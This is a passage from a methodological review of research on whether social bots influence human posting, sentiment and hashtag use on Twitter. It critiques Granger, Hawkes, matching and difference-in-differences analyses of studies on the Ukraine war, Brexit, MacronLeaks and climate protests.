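λ(t) = μ + α_X Σ g(t − t_i) + α_Y Σ g(t − t_j)

The first sum covers earlier bot posts and the second covers earlier human posts. The function g describes how the effect of a post fades, α_X and α_Y set the strength of the effects, and μ is the background rate at which people post regardless of earlier posts. The model can assign a probable cause to each post. Suppose that at some moment the background rate is 2 posts an hour, recent bot posts add 6 and recent human posts add 2. A human post at that moment then has a 60% probability of being a response to a bot.

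*Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) uses this approach to estimate how web communities influence each other, and *Hawkes Process for Understanding the Influence of Pathogenic Social Media Accounts* (2019) applies it to harmful accounts. The results are easy to understand because a researcher can report how many human posts the bots caused, but that number is correct only if the model includes every important cause.

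Suppose a news story raises the human rate from 2 posts an hour to 10, and bots react a few minutes before humans do. If the model assumes a constant background rate, only earlier posts can explain the other 8 posts an hour, so the researcher will attribute many of them to the bots. Homophily can also make independent activity look like influence. *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers* (2018) used Hawkes processes to simulate users who had no influence on each other but whose background rates depended on their characteristics. Their activity was still strongly correlated with the social network.

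One remedy is to let the background rate vary, as *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* (2020) does to separate outside events from chain reactions. According to the paper, this may fail to detect either, even when the model is correct. A background rate flexible enough to follow the news from hour to hour could also absorb a real response to bots.

*Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025) gives conditions under which researchers can infer a hidden process from its effects on the processes they observe. One assumption is that all influences fade over time in the same way, which is doubtful for a mixture of bots and humans because they react at very different speeds.

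## Time-series studies of bots and human users

Several research groups have applied these tests to political discussions on Twitter. Smart and colleagues came closest to studying a contest between hashtags. They used both the text-based measure of information flow and Granger tests on tweets from the first two weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Other studies covered the Brexit referendum, three American campaigns and a French election. Most measured how bots relate to the volume, topics or tone of other users' posts, and few looked at hashtags specifically.

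### Hashtags for and against Russia in 2022

Smart and colleagues collected about 5.2 million tweets, reposts, quotes and replies from 23 February to 8 March 2022. Each contained at least one of 12 hashtags: #StandWithPutin, #StandWithRussia, #SupportRussia, #StandWithUkraine, #StandWithZelenskyy and #SupportUkraine, and the same six with an "I" in front. The researchers labelled each tweet by the side whose hashtags it used more, and each account by its most common type of tweet. By this rule 90.2% of accounts were pro-Ukrainian, 6.8% were pro-Russian and 3.0% were balanced.

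Smart and colleagues then ran Botometer on a random 26.5% of the accounts that had posted in English. Botometer gives separate scores for six kinds of bot, including spammers, fake followers and bots that openly describe themselves as bots. They labelled an account a bot if its highest score was above 0.43. They counted 256,243 bots among the 474,625 scored accounts, or 54%.

That is far more than the 7 to 11% that people found when they labelled accounts by hand in other political discussions. Taking the highest of six scores gives a human account six chances to be classed as a bot. If each score independently exceeded 0.43 for 10% of humans, 47% of humans would count as bots. The errors are probably correlated, so the share would be lower, but many of the "bots" in this study are likely to be people.

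To measure influence through text, the researchers pooled the tweets by side and account type into groups such as pro-Russian spammers and pro-Ukrainian non-bots. Pooling gave them enough text for an estimate. They calculated the net information flow between each pair of groups from the cross-entropy rates of the pooled texts. To test whether the groups really differed, they shuffled the group labels among the tweets, rebuilt the pools and recalculated the flows.

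Pro-Russian non-bots had the largest outward flows, into pro-Ukrainian and balanced groups. Pro-Ukrainian bots had significant flows into pro-Ukrainian non-bots, but no pro-Ukrainian group had a significant flow into a pro-Russian one. In their abstract, Smart and colleagues report significant flows from bot-like to non-bot accounts. They are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they describe the significant flows into non-bot groups as few and conclude that bot-like accounts tend to influence each other's content but do not generally influence other users.

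Even the result for pro-Russian non-bots is uncertain, because the researchers inferred each account's side from its hashtags. In Ren's analysis of #IStandWithPutin, 22% of the tweets came from pro-Ukrainian users hijacking the hashtag. Smart and colleagues' rule would count such a tweet as pro-Russian unless it also contained enough pro-Ukrainian hashtags. Some of the "pro-Russian" people whose words predicted those of pro-Ukrainian users may therefore have been pro-Ukrainian. The shuffling test can't rule this out, because it only shows that the groups' texts differ more than expected by chance.

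The direction of the flows is also in doubt, because Smart and colleagues print the same net-flow formula as South and colleagues, and its sign appears to be reversed. If their software used the formula as printed, pro-Russian non-bots would be the group that others influenced most, and the flow among pro-Ukrainian accounts would run from people to bots.

### Sentiment, angst and words about government

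Smart and colleagues also tested whether bot activity predicts the sentiment of the discussion. They measured bot activity as the average bot score of the accounts posting in each hour. To estimate the sentiment of non-bots, they averaged the sentiment of all tweets but gave less weight to accounts with high bot scores. After removing trends and the daily cycle, they found a significant link between the two series (p = 0.0004), with sentiment rising before bot activity as well as after it. They wrote that there might be confounding factors and that bots might have no overall effect on sentiment.

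The average bot score is a poor measure of the number of bot posts. Suppose bots with a score of 0.8 post 100 tweets an hour and humans with a score of 0.2 post 900. The average is 0.26. If 500 of the human tweets disappear, the average rises to 0.32, although the bots still post 100 tweets an hour. This is a serious flaw in a test for displacement, because people leaving a hashtag would look like an increase in bot activity.

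Weighting the sentiment by bot score also leaves some of the bots' sentiment in the average. With the same scores, bots that write 10% of the tweets account for about 3% of the weighted average, and bots that write half account for 20%. If the bots' tweets are more positive than the humans', "non-bot" sentiment will rise when the bots become more active, even if no human changes their tone.

Researchers also interpret two-way results differently. Smart and colleagues took theirs as a warning about confounders, whereas *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* treated both a two-way link and no link as evidence that bots and humans drove a discussion together.

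The Granger tests on vocabulary gave the strongest results. Smart and colleagues used a dictionary tool to count words in categories such as "angst" (fear and worry) and "work", whose most common words included "president" and "government". For each kind of bot and each category, they tested whether the bots' average score over the previous 12 hours improved a forecast of how often people used those words. Bots' scores predicted more angst words (p = 0.0002), with the largest coefficient at a lag of seven hours. Self-declared bots' scores predicted more work words, with a lag of five hours (p < 10⁻¹⁷). The researchers corrected for testing many pairs, and a p-value this small would remain significant after any reasonable correction. They concluded that self-declared bots drive more angst about governments, and even suggested that bots could be influencing people's decisions about whether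 to flee their homes.

These conclusions go well beyond what the tests show. The word counts cover the whole discussion, including the bots' own tweets. The series for self-declared bots is the average self-declared score of everyone who posted, but only 1,723 accounts, 0.4% of those scored, were labeled self-declared bots. Most of the movement in the series must therefore come from other accounts.

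The lags are also suspicious. Four kinds of bot were all most strongly linked with angst after seven hours and with work after five. If bots were causing the change, some kinds would probably work faster than others, whereas a shared daily rhythm would give them all the same lag. In early March, New York is five hours behind London and seven behind Kyiv. If scores rise when Europeans are awake and American users later post more about politics, the test would find a lag of about this length even if bots had no influence. Smart and colleagues describe removing the daily cycle for the sentiment test but not for the vocabulary tests.

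War news is an obvious common cause, but Smart and colleagues included no time series for it in their tests. Bot scores jumped on 2 March, when Russia captured Kherson, and on 4 March, when it captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. On 2 March the average score of active pro-Russian accounts rose from 0.535 to 0.593, while that of pro-Ukrainian accounts fell from 0.585 to 0.562. Smart and colleagues took this as further evidence that bots had made the pro-Russian hashtags trend. But a trending hashtag also attracts new and rarely active users, whom Botometer tends to score highly, so the trending could have raised the bot scores instead.

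The study could not detect people moving to a hashtag outside its list of 12. Somebody who dropped #IStandWithPutin for a hashtag about sanctions would disappear from the data. Smart and colleagues partly acknowledge this, warning that information may have been "shifting to different hashtags" after 4 March, when Twitter removed more than 100 accounts that had pushed #IStandWithPutin. They could have looked for movement among the 12 hashtags, but they assigned each account to one side for the whole fortnight, which hides anyone who switched.

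### How many human posts does a bot post produce?

In *Social Media, Sentiment and Public Opinions*, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2018) estimated how humans responded, measured in numbers of posts. They analysed about 2.7 million tweets containing "Brexit", from 24 May to 17 August 2016, and 7.2 million tweets about the US presidential election, from 8 October to 8 December 2016. They used campaign hashtags to assign tweets to a side.

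They identified bots with rules instead of a trained classifier. They flagged an account on a given day if it posted an unusually large number of tweets (at least 10 about Brexit or 15 about the US election), was very active between midnight and 6 a.m., posted the same text three or more times, or was new and unusually busy. They classified an account as a bot if they had flagged it on most of its days.

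They counted posts in 10-minute intervals and fitted a separate regression for each delay h:

ln H(t + h) = α_h ln S(t) + β_h ln O(t) + controls

H is the number of posts by humans on one side, S is the number by bots on the same side and O is the number by bots on the opposite side. The controls are bot and human activity in 24 earlier intervals, the day of the campaign, and the hour and day of the week, among others. Because the volumes are in logarithms, α_h is the percentage change in human posts that goes with a 1% rise in bot posts. The researchers converted it into posts by multiplying it by the average ratio of human to bot posts. For example, if α_h is 0.1 and humans post 20 times as much as bots, each additional bot post goes with 0.1 × 20 = 2 more human posts.

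On the side that favored leaving the European Union, each post by a bot was associated with about two more posts by humans in the same 10 minutes. On the "remain" side, the figure was about 0.7. Humans hardly responded to bots on the other side, and most of the response to bots on their own side disappeared within two to four hours. The pattern in the US election was similar. Bots were at least as effective as humans at influencing people on the opposing side, though both effects were small.

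The estimate depends on the assumption that bots do not respond to humans within the same 10 minutes. Gorodnichenko and colleagues defended this assumption by showing that bots rarely reposted human tweets, but a bot can also respond by posting something new. The assumption also does not rule out shared causes. Suppose a politician makes a striking claim in a televised debate, and "leave" bots post 10 more tweets while "leave" humans post 20 more. The method would give a multiplier of two even if the humans never saw a bot's tweet. The day and hour controls remove regular patterns, but not the effect of a one-time event like this.

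Missed bots are another likely source of error. Gorodnichenko and colleagues estimated that they had only about 1% of the tweets matching their keywords, yet they based their daily thresholds on studies of accounts' normal activity. An account that posted 100 tweets a day about Brexit would appear in their sample about once a day, far below the threshold of 10. Many bots would then count as humans, and their posts could inflate the multiplier. The researchers reported that their labels matched Botometer's for 90% of accounts, but if Botometer labelled 10% of accounts as bots, a rule that called every account human would match it just as well.

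They also simulated the campaigns without bots. On the day before the referendum, 62.8% of human tweets that took a side were pro-"leave", compared with 60.7% in the simulation. Across British regions, each additional percentage point in the "leave" share of tweets was associated with 0.85 points more of the vote. Multiplying the difference by this ratio, the researchers suggested that bots could account for 1.76 points of the "leave" vote, possibly enough to affect the outcome. But "leave" won 51.9% of the vote, so by this estimate it would still have won with 50.1%. In the United States, they estimated that Trump's share of human tweets was 48.4% with bots and would have been 53.9% without them, which implies that bots helped Clinton, who lost. Both calculations also assume that additional tweets produce additional votes, but people in each region may have tweeted and voted according to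 the same existing opinions.

This study offers some evidence about displacement. If "leave" bots had drawn people away from "remain" hashtags, "remain" humans should have posted less after a surge of "leave" bot posts, but their estimated response was close to zero. This is evidence against a large, quick loss of posts to the other side, but the test wouldn't detect people moving between two "leave" hashtags or dropping the subject altogether.

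### Bots and the issues that others raise

Communication researchers usually test whether bots change which issues people discuss, an effect they call agenda-building or agenda-setting. In *Social bots as agenda-builders* (2026), Philip Arceneaux and four colleagues studied 935,021 tweets from May to November 2022, during Ohio's campaigns for governor, the US Senate and the House of Representatives. They compared 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public found through 24 keywords and hashtags, and 2,064 accounts that a bot classifier had scored above 0.5. They used keyword lists to identify 17 issues, measured the tone of the tweets and ran Granger tests between the four groups.

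Bots' clearest effect was on tone. Their tweets predicted both positive and negative sentiment in the campaigns' tweets, and the negative effect was about twice as strong. Bots' tweets also predicted how much the campaigns talked about four of the issues, but they predicted the attention of the press and the public to only one issue each. The public's tweets predicted the bots' attention to eight issues, so the bots seem to have followed the public more than they led it.

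The University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment* (2026) reports that the researchers described the bots' impact as "moderate". Arceneaux put it more strongly in an interview with Ohio public radio, saying that bots "to a certain extent elbowed the campaigns" into discussing issues more than they might have wanted (Donaldson, *Study: How bots influence Ohio elections on social media*, 2026).

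Chance could explain part of the result. If the researchers tested each of the 17 issues at the 5% level, an average of about 0.85 issues would appear significant in each direction even if no group influenced another. Bots led the press on one issue and the public on one, which is what chance would produce. Chance is a less likely explanation for the four issues on which bots led the campaigns and the eight on which the public led the bots, but a hidden cause could still account for them. The four groups linked issues with each other in very similar ways every month, as they would if they were all reacting to the same news.

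The finding that the press was nearly immune does not match earlier work on the pandemic. Duan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Agents in the Hybrid Media System*, found that bots made up 9% of accounts in their data and that bot activity predicted news coverage in line with partisan narratives. They left the mechanism to future research. Journalists may have taken up what bots promoted, but partisan outlets and the operators of partisan bots may also have picked the same stories independently.

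Researchers in China have studied how long such effects take. Zhao and Zhang (2023) compared bots, news media and the public in Twitter discussion of COVID-19. Bots mainly drew responses on concrete issues, and these responses came and faded quickly. News media mainly drew responses on abstract issues, which took longer to appear and lasted longer. The difference could be real, since a bot can repeat a specific claim more easily than it can frame a debate. But concrete issues also tend to come with dated events, such as a new case count, to which everyone responds quickly. In a separate study of the trade dispute between China and the United States, Zhao found that bots influenced which issues the public discussed. Influence over how those issues were described ran from bots to the public in some cases, from the public to bots in others, and sometimes both ways. As in the Ohio results, bots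 and people follow each other, and the balance depends on what the researchers measure.

### Complexity and uncertainty within one hashtag

Time-series methods can also describe a discussion as a whole instead of testing one group against another. Bulat and Hilbert (2025), in *Quantifying Bot Impact*, asked whether a discussion becomes more or less predictable when more bots take part. They collected about 395,000 tweets with #demdebate during the first Democratic presidential debate of 2019 and used software to score each tweet for anger, fear, sadness, joy and disgust. For each emotion, they sorted the scores into four levels and cut the stream into sequences of 3,000 consecutive tweets, which gave 650 sequences in total.

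They calculated two quantities for each sequence. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next tweet's level that remains when the earlier ones are known. Predictive complexity is the amount of information about the past that the best possible forecast needs. Suppose there are only two kinds of tweet, calm and angry:

| Pattern | Entropy rate (bits) | Predictive complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
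| Each tweet is calm or angry at random, with equal chances | 1 | 0 |
| Calm and angry tweets strictly alternate | 0 | 1 |
| An angry tweet is always followed by a calm one, and after a calm tweet both are equally likely | 0.67 | 0.92 |

In the random case, the past doesn't help predict the next tweet. In the alternating case, the last tweet is enough to predict the next one with certainty. The last row combines structure with randomness, which is why both quantities can rise together.

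Bulat and Hilbert found that complexity and the entropy rate were both higher in sequences whose accounts had higher average Botometer scores. With controls for tweet length, word length and the timing of posts, the regression coefficients were 0.151 for complexity and 0.113 for the entropy rate (p < 0.001 for both). They suggested that coordinated amplification might add patterns to a discussion while making the rest of it harder to predict.

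The size of this association is difficult to judge. The coefficient for the timing variable was only 0.003 but highly significant, which could hardly happen with 650 sequences if the researchers had put all the variables on a common scale. The average bot score ranged only from 0.024 to 0.081, so the study compares discussions with very few bots to discussions with slightly more. The five emotions come from the same tweets, so the 650 sequences contain only about 130 different values of the bot score. Treating the sequences as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

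The sequences also include the bots' own tweets, so human behaviour need not have changed. Bulat and Hilbert state that they cannot establish causation. Heated or fragmented conversations may attract bots, and the course of the debate may have affected both the conversations and the bots' activity. They looked at a single hashtag, so more uncertainty about the emotion of the next tweet does not show whether people spread out over other hashtags. Hashtag entropy would measure that, but for tweets collected by a single hashtag it would cover only the other tags that people added alongside it.

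### Bucha on two platforms

*A multidisciplinary framework for deconstructing bots' pluripotency in dualistic antagonism* (Xu, Sasahara and colleagues, 2024) compared X and Reddit in the weeks around the discovery of murdered civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The paper's data description lists 2.3 million English and 0.4 million Japanese tweets from 28 March to 30 April 2022, and about a million English and 13,000 German comments from Reddit. Its abstract, however, gives more than 20 million tweets. To detect bots, the study used a Botometer threshold of 0.7 for X and different software for Reddit.

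By these labels, bots made up 65% of the English-speaking users and 78% of the Japanese-speaking users in the core of the X repost network, but only about 20 to 24% of Reddit users. Xu and colleagues attributed this gap to the platforms, but it may come from differences between the two classifiers. They classed their three most reposted English accounts as bots. These accounts belonged to the newspaper The Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's foreign minister and a journalist.

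This study is sometimes relevant to arguments about bots because it uses Granger tests, but the tests run between languages. English activity predicted Japanese activity on X and German activity on Reddit, and neither predicted English activity. Discussion in English may have influenced the others, or English-speaking users, who were far more numerous, may have reacted to the news sooner. The Reddit series was daily, so a month of data gives about 30 observations for a regression that has 11 coefficients with five lags.

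Xu and colleagues reported only ordinary correlations between the activity of bots and humans. Bots' activity correlated much more strongly with that of humans on their own side than with that of humans on the other side. Xu and colleagues expected this because they assumed that bots target like-minded people, but the pattern could also arise because supporters of one side respond to the same events. They cite Smart and colleagues as finding that bots significantly influenced humans, which is what that study's abstract claims, although its body makes a weaker claim.

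The discussions in these studies all took place before language-model bots became common. *Speaking like Humans, Spreading like Machines* (2025) studied bots on the Chinese platform Weibo and found that older bots had a limited guiding role and that bots posting AI-written content had a larger one. It compared networks and did not test time series.

### The timing of MacronLeaks

Two days before the final round of the French presidential election on 7 May 2017, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Ferrara (2017), in *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, tracked the resulting Twitter campaign against Macron minute by minute. Ferrara collected nearly 17 million tweets about the election from 27 April to 7 May, and about 350,000 of them, or 2%, contained one of five hashtags associated with it, such as #MacronLeaks and #MacronGate.

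Use of these hashtags began on the afternoon of 30 April, before the documents appeared, and surged on 5 and 6 May to a peak of nearly 300 tweets a minute. The whole election discussion averaged 300 to 1,500 tweets a minute in the daytime, so the campaign was much more prominent at its height than its overall 2% share suggests.

The timeline doesn't show that bots caused the surge. Jack Posobiec, an American far-right activist, had shared a link to the documents, and then WikiLeaks did so from its official account. Either could have brought in thousands of people within minutes. Ferrara found evidence of an organised bot operation, including accounts that had supported Trump in 2016, gone silent after that election and come back to attack Macron. But most of the users who engaged with the campaign were foreigners already interested in far-right topics, which Ferrara gave as the reason for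 its limited success.

Many #MacronLeaks participants seem to have come from outside the ordinary election discussion. If the hashtag had drawn French voters out of that discussion, its participants should have been mostly French and previously active there. The general volume of election tweets also kept its daily rhythm and rose slightly towards election day. This is consistent with the hashtag adding posts to the discussion without taking many from it, although a small loss would not show up in a total of 17 million tweets.

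### What these studies have measured about hashtags

How researchers collected tweets determines whether they could have seen people changing hashtags. The table gives each study's selection rule and outcome.

| Study | How the researchers selected tweets | Outcome they followed over time | Could it show movement between hashtags? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart and colleagues | 12 hashtags | Text, sentiment and types of word | Only among the 12, and they did not test for it |
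| Gorodnichenko and colleagues | Keywords such as "Brexit" | Human posts for each side | Between the two sides |
| Arceneaux and colleagues | Chosen accounts, plus 24 keywords and hashtags | Issues and tone | For the chosen accounts, but they followed issues |
| Bulat and Hilbert | One hashtag | Emotions in all tweets | No |
| Xu and colleagues | "Bucha" with words for Russia or Ukraine | Size and depth of cascades in each language | No |
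| Ferrara | 23 election terms | Tweets per minute | Only in the totals |

In the most direct test, Gorodnichenko and colleagues detected no loss of posts on one side when bots on the other side became more active. Ferrara's timeline suggests the same. Neither result rules out movement between hashtags on the same side, such as #YaMeCanse and #YaMeCanse2 in the same protest, which is the kind of movement that decoys and flooding would produce.

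The campaign and newspaper accounts in the Ohio study are better suited to a test of displacement, because the researchers chose the accounts in advance and could follow them whatever they wrote about. The same approach would work for ordinary users. Suppose 1,000 people used hashtag A in the week before bots flooded it, and 300 of them stopped in the following week. A researcher who has only the tweets with hashtag A can't tell what those 300 did next. With all their posts, the researcher might find that 120 had moved to hashtag B, 30 had moved to other hashtags and 150 had stopped posting about the subject. Only the 120 may have been displaced to B, and the researcher would still need to know how many would have moved in a week without bots.

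## Comparisons of users and communities with more and less exposure to bots

Researchers can estimate what those 1,000 people would have done without bots by looking at similar people who encountered fewer. They have compared individual users, whole communities and individual posts in this way. These comparisons are difficult because people who encounter many bots tend to differ from people who don't, often in ways that also affect what they post.

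### Matching and regression adjustment

In matching, a researcher pairs each exposed user with an unexposed user who has similar measured characteristics, such as account age or number of followers, and compares what the two do afterwards. Regression adjustment does the same job with an equation:

outcome = a + b × exposure + c × characteristics + error

Here b is the estimated effect of exposure among users with the same characteristics. Both methods remove differences that the researcher has measured, but unmeasured differences can still cause a large bias.

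Suppose 1,000 users saw bot posts in hashtag B, 1,000 others did not, and the bots influenced nobody. Of the exposed users, 800 were already interested in B's subject, compared with 200 of the unexposed. In both groups, 25% of the interested users and 5% of the others later use B. The researcher can't observe interest, but knows who used a related hashtag in the previous month. In both groups, 80% of the interested users and 20% of the others had used one.

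| Comparison | Exposed users who use B | Unexposed users who use B | Apparent effect of bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 21.0% | 9.0% | 12.0 points |
| Only users of the related hashtag | 23.8% | 15.0% | 8.8 points |
| Only users who had not used it | 15.0% | 6.2% | 8.8 points |
| Only interested users | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |

Matching on the related hashtag removes only about a quarter of the false effect, even though the two groups now match on everything the researcher measured. A regression that controls for the hashtag also gives 8.8 points. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

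### Why hidden homophily looks like influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that this problem is general. If an unmeasured trait affects both whom people connect with and how they behave, observational data can't separate influence from homophily without strong further assumptions. They illustrate this with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, but they may also have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. An observer who only watches them jump can't tell which explanation is right. Holding Joey back would test for influence, because it would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example mattered.

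In the proof, Y_i(t) is what person i does at time t, X_i is i's unmeasured trait, and people with similar traits are more likely to form ties. If i has a tie to j, then:

- j's earlier behaviour, Y_j(t−1), gives information about j's trait
- j's trait gives information about i's trait, because the two have a tie
- i's trait affects i's later behaviour, Y_i(t).

So j's past behaviour predicts i's future behaviour even if j has no influence on i. Controlling for i's own past behaviour doesn't remove this association, because past behaviour reveals the trait only imperfectly. Assuming that all the relationships are linear doesn't remove it either.

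The argument also works if j is a bot, whose "trait" is the subject its operator chose.

Aral and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the take-up of an online service was due to people copying their contacts. They matched users on 46 characteristics using a propensity score, the estimated probability that a user with given characteristics is exposed. Shalizi and Thomas objected that any homophily the 46 characteristics missed would count as influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) notes that data rich enough to control for all homophily are expensive, and that existing network data are very rarely detailed enough. It also discusses environmental confounding, in which people with ties to each other share surroundings that affect them all. For example, followers of the same local bot network may all live near the same power station.

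Analysts can also mistake influence for the effect of a personal trait. In a simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people copied their neighbours in a network, and a trait that had no effect on their choices came to predict those choices strongly. If bots drew people into a hashtag, an analyst could therefore wrongly conclude that those people's politics had brought them there.

According to the proof, researchers can identify the effect if they measure either the part of the trait that affects behaviour or the part that affects ties. X could come closer than outsiders to measuring the part that affects ties, because it has the predictions that its ranking model used to choose who saw a bot's post. Shalizi and Thomas also mention finding a contact who is similar to the person but could not have influenced them. Any apparent influence from that contact shows how large the bias is. For bots, researchers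 could use posts on the same subject that X had hidden from the user, but they would again need X's data.

### When people come into contact with bots

Comparing the same person before and after contact with a bot controls for characteristics that don't change, such as a lasting interest in politics. *Behavioral changes associated with interacting with bots on Twitter* (Babutsidze and Vincileoni, 2022) makes this comparison for 54,106 American users who had mentioned one of 50 accounts. The accounts came from a list of 2,752 that Twitter had removed and that became public through Congress in 2017. The researchers call them bots, but they were Internet Research Agency accounts, and people ran many of them by hand. More than half of the users had mentioned @ten_gop, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party.

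In the month of first contact, users wrote about three times as many tweets as in the baseline period, which ended two years before the contact. Their tweets were also twice as long. Posting then fell gradually, and after 14 months it was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

However, posting began to rise about six months before the contact, so the contact can't have caused all of the increase. Babutsidze and Vincileoni suggest that users may have been seeing the accounts' posts for months before they replied. They reject the idea that people became more active for other reasons and then came across one of the accounts, because they think that would be extremely unlikely to produce a sharp peak in the month of contact.

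Users could easily show a peak in tweeting around their contact with a bot even if the bot had no effect, because they are more likely to mention it in months when they tweet more. Suppose a user writes 100 tweets in each of 11 months and 1,000 in the month of an election, and every tweet has the same small chance of mentioning the bot. The contact is then ten times as likely to fall in the election month as in any other given month. Across many such users, the month of contact would contain 529 tweets on average, about three times the overall monthly average of 175. If busy periods build up and fade over several months, the months around the contact would also be busier than usual.

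A later study with the same accounts added a control group. *Predicting Bot Vulnerability from Posting Trajectories* (Koerner, Staicu and colleagues, 2026) paired users who had contacted one of the accounts with users who had not, matching them on US state and the year they joined Twitter. This left 9,586 pairs for analysis. In the year before contact, the users who went on to contact an account posted more and more as the date approached, while the controls stayed fairly stable. This difference is useful for predicting who will contact a bot, which was the study's aim, but it complicates estimates of the effect of contact because the two groups were already diverging beforehand.

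*Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) measured a similar bias over minutes instead of months. Iannelli and Ai, who work at the commercial firm Scrunch AI, used records of browsing, searches and chatbot use from people who had agreed to share them. People search the web more than usual after a chatbot answers a question, but they often ask the question during a busy stretch, when they would have searched anyway. Iannelli and Ai picked other moments when the same person had been about as active but had received no answer. Treating these "inert timestamps" as answers reproduced 76% of the apparent increase in searches.

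Matching users on their activity over the previous 30 days, a common control, did not help. Inert timestamps still reproduced 75% of the increase, because a monthly average is a poor measure of what someone is doing in a particular half hour. A before-and-after comparison made chatbot answers seem to cut searching by about half, because searches were more frequent in the half hour before an answer than in the half hour after it, but around four fifths of this drop also appeared at the inert timestamps.

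The best comparison was with moments when the same person's recent activity had been similar. It reduced the estimated increase from 2.87 searches an hour to 0.79, and inert timestamps reproduced only 7% of it. But in simulations with no true effect, this comparison could also fail if the timing of events depended on something the matching omitted.

Iannelli and Ai found the same pattern in public records of Wikipedia discussion pages and of tags on the film site MovieLens, although they did not study bots or hashtags. In those records, timestamps that had no effect on users reproduced the whole increase. A reply to a bot is the same kind of event, since the user chooses when to send it. Researchers could test for the bias by picking moments when a user was just as active on Twitter but contacted no bot, and checking whether the user's later posts change as much as they do after a reply to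 a bot.

### Extinction Rebellion, 2019

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, combined a time-series analysis with a matched comparison of users. They collected 201,010 tweets about the climate movement Extinction Rebellion from 18 November to 10 December 2019. They labelled an account a bot if Botometer gave it a complete automation probability of at least 0.65 and at least one of their own classifiers agreed. These criteria classified 48% of the accounts as bots, far more than people have found when labelling accounts by hand. By these labels, 54% of humans' reposts were of bots' tweets.

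For the time-series analysis, the researchers used software to sort the tweets into topics and looked for cascades, periods of at least two hours when a topic was unusually prominent. They found cascades in four topics and counted tweets by bots and by humans in each 5-minute interval. They used a vector error correction model, which predicts the change in each series from recent changes in both and from how far the two have drifted from their usual relationship. The model also controls for reposts of 11 news outlets, including the BBC and CNN, so it guards against common causes better than most of the Granger studies did.

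The number of bot tweets predicted the number of human tweets in three of the four cascades, with coefficients of 57.9, 3.4 and 0.5. In two of these three, bots predicted humans significantly more strongly than humans predicted bots. A hundredfold difference between discussions of the same movement in the same month is hard to explain as a stable human response to bots. The stronger prediction from bots to humans also doesn't show who was influencing whom. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and some people's past behaviour still predicted other people's behaviour more strongly than the reverse.

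The results on sentiment depended on the method. Li and colleagues' preprint, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, applied Granger tests to the same cascades. The sentiment of bots' tweets predicted that of humans' tweets in three cascades, and the reverse was true in one. In the published version, which used the new model, human sentiment predicted bot sentiment in three cascades, and bot sentiment predicted human sentiment in one. The researchers then concluded that humans drove the tone of the discussion. Because the result reversed when the model changed, it is weak evidence for either direction.

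The matched comparison covered a longer period. Li and colleagues identified 303 active users who had replied to or quoted a bot, and 184 similar users who had not. They measured similarity from ten profile characteristics, including numbers of tweets, followers and likes and how quickly these had grown. The distance between two users p and q was

d(p, q) = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p₁₀ − q₁₀)²]

As printed, the formula does not put the characteristics on a common scale. If the researchers did not rescale them first, two otherwise identical users with 20,000 and 21,000 tweets would be far apart, while a large difference in the ratio of followers to accounts followed would hardly matter. Two other matching methods gave similar results. But none of the ten characteristics measures users' opinions of the protests or whether they were in the middle of an argument.

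The researchers then used a difference-in-differences model, which compares how much each group changed:

Y_it = α + β₁Treat_i + β₂Post_t + β₃(Treat_i × Post_t) + e_it

Y_it is the number or average sentiment of user i's tweets about the protests on day t. Treat is 1 for users who contacted a bot, Post is 1 for the 30 days after the contact and 0 for the 30 days before, and β₃ is the estimated effect. For example, if average sentiment fell from 0.10 to 0.02 among exposed users and from 0.12 to 0.09 among matched users, β₃ would be −0.08 − (−0.03) = −0.05.

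Sentiment fell after contact with any kind of bot, relative to the matched users. The fall was largest among people who had been neutral about the protests. Supporters also became more negative, while opponents were not significantly affected. Users tweeted slightly more after contact with "astroturf" bots, which resemble accounts known to have faked grassroots political support. The increase was about one tweet for every two encounters. Users tweeted less after contact with other kinds of bots.

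The "engagement" in the paper's title means support for the protests, which the researchers measured by having ChatGPT 3.5 rate each user's tweets from −1 to 1. Contact with bots did not change it. About 9% of exposed users and 10% of matched users moved towards neutrality, while 7% of exposed users and 6% of matched users switched sides. This is good evidence against large-scale conversion, though the samples are too small to rule out a shift of a few percentage points.

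The fall in sentiment is harder to interpret. Difference-in-differences is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the bots. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the contact, but for sentiment the p-value was 0.076, and a test with so few users could miss a modest divergence. People who were already getting angrier about the protests were probably more likely to reply to a provocative tweet, and their later tweets would have been more negative even without the bots. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured factors may have affected the results.

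The matched users had not replied to or quoted a bot, but most had probably read bots' tweets, since these made up more than half of what humans reposted. The study therefore compares people who answered bots with people most of whom had probably only seen them. Li and colleagues argue that earlier contact with bots in the control group would make their estimates too small. This is true if contact always has an effect in the same direction, but their own results for the number of tweets differ between kinds of bot.

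The study can't show displacement, because the count includes only tweets about Extinction Rebellion.

### Ties between Black Lives Matter supporters, 2020

In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, the same researchers, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), later studied whether people kept reposting each other. This study is the closest observational test so far of whether bots fragment a discussion. They collected about 2.5 million tweets about Black Lives Matter from 7 and 8 June 2020, two weeks after the death of George Floyd. They counted two users as tied if one had reposted or quoted the other, and kept the core of this network, in which everyone had ties to at least two other members. They then examined the same 92,078 users on 1 and 2 May, before the protests began, and on 1 and 2 September, when the protests had subsided.

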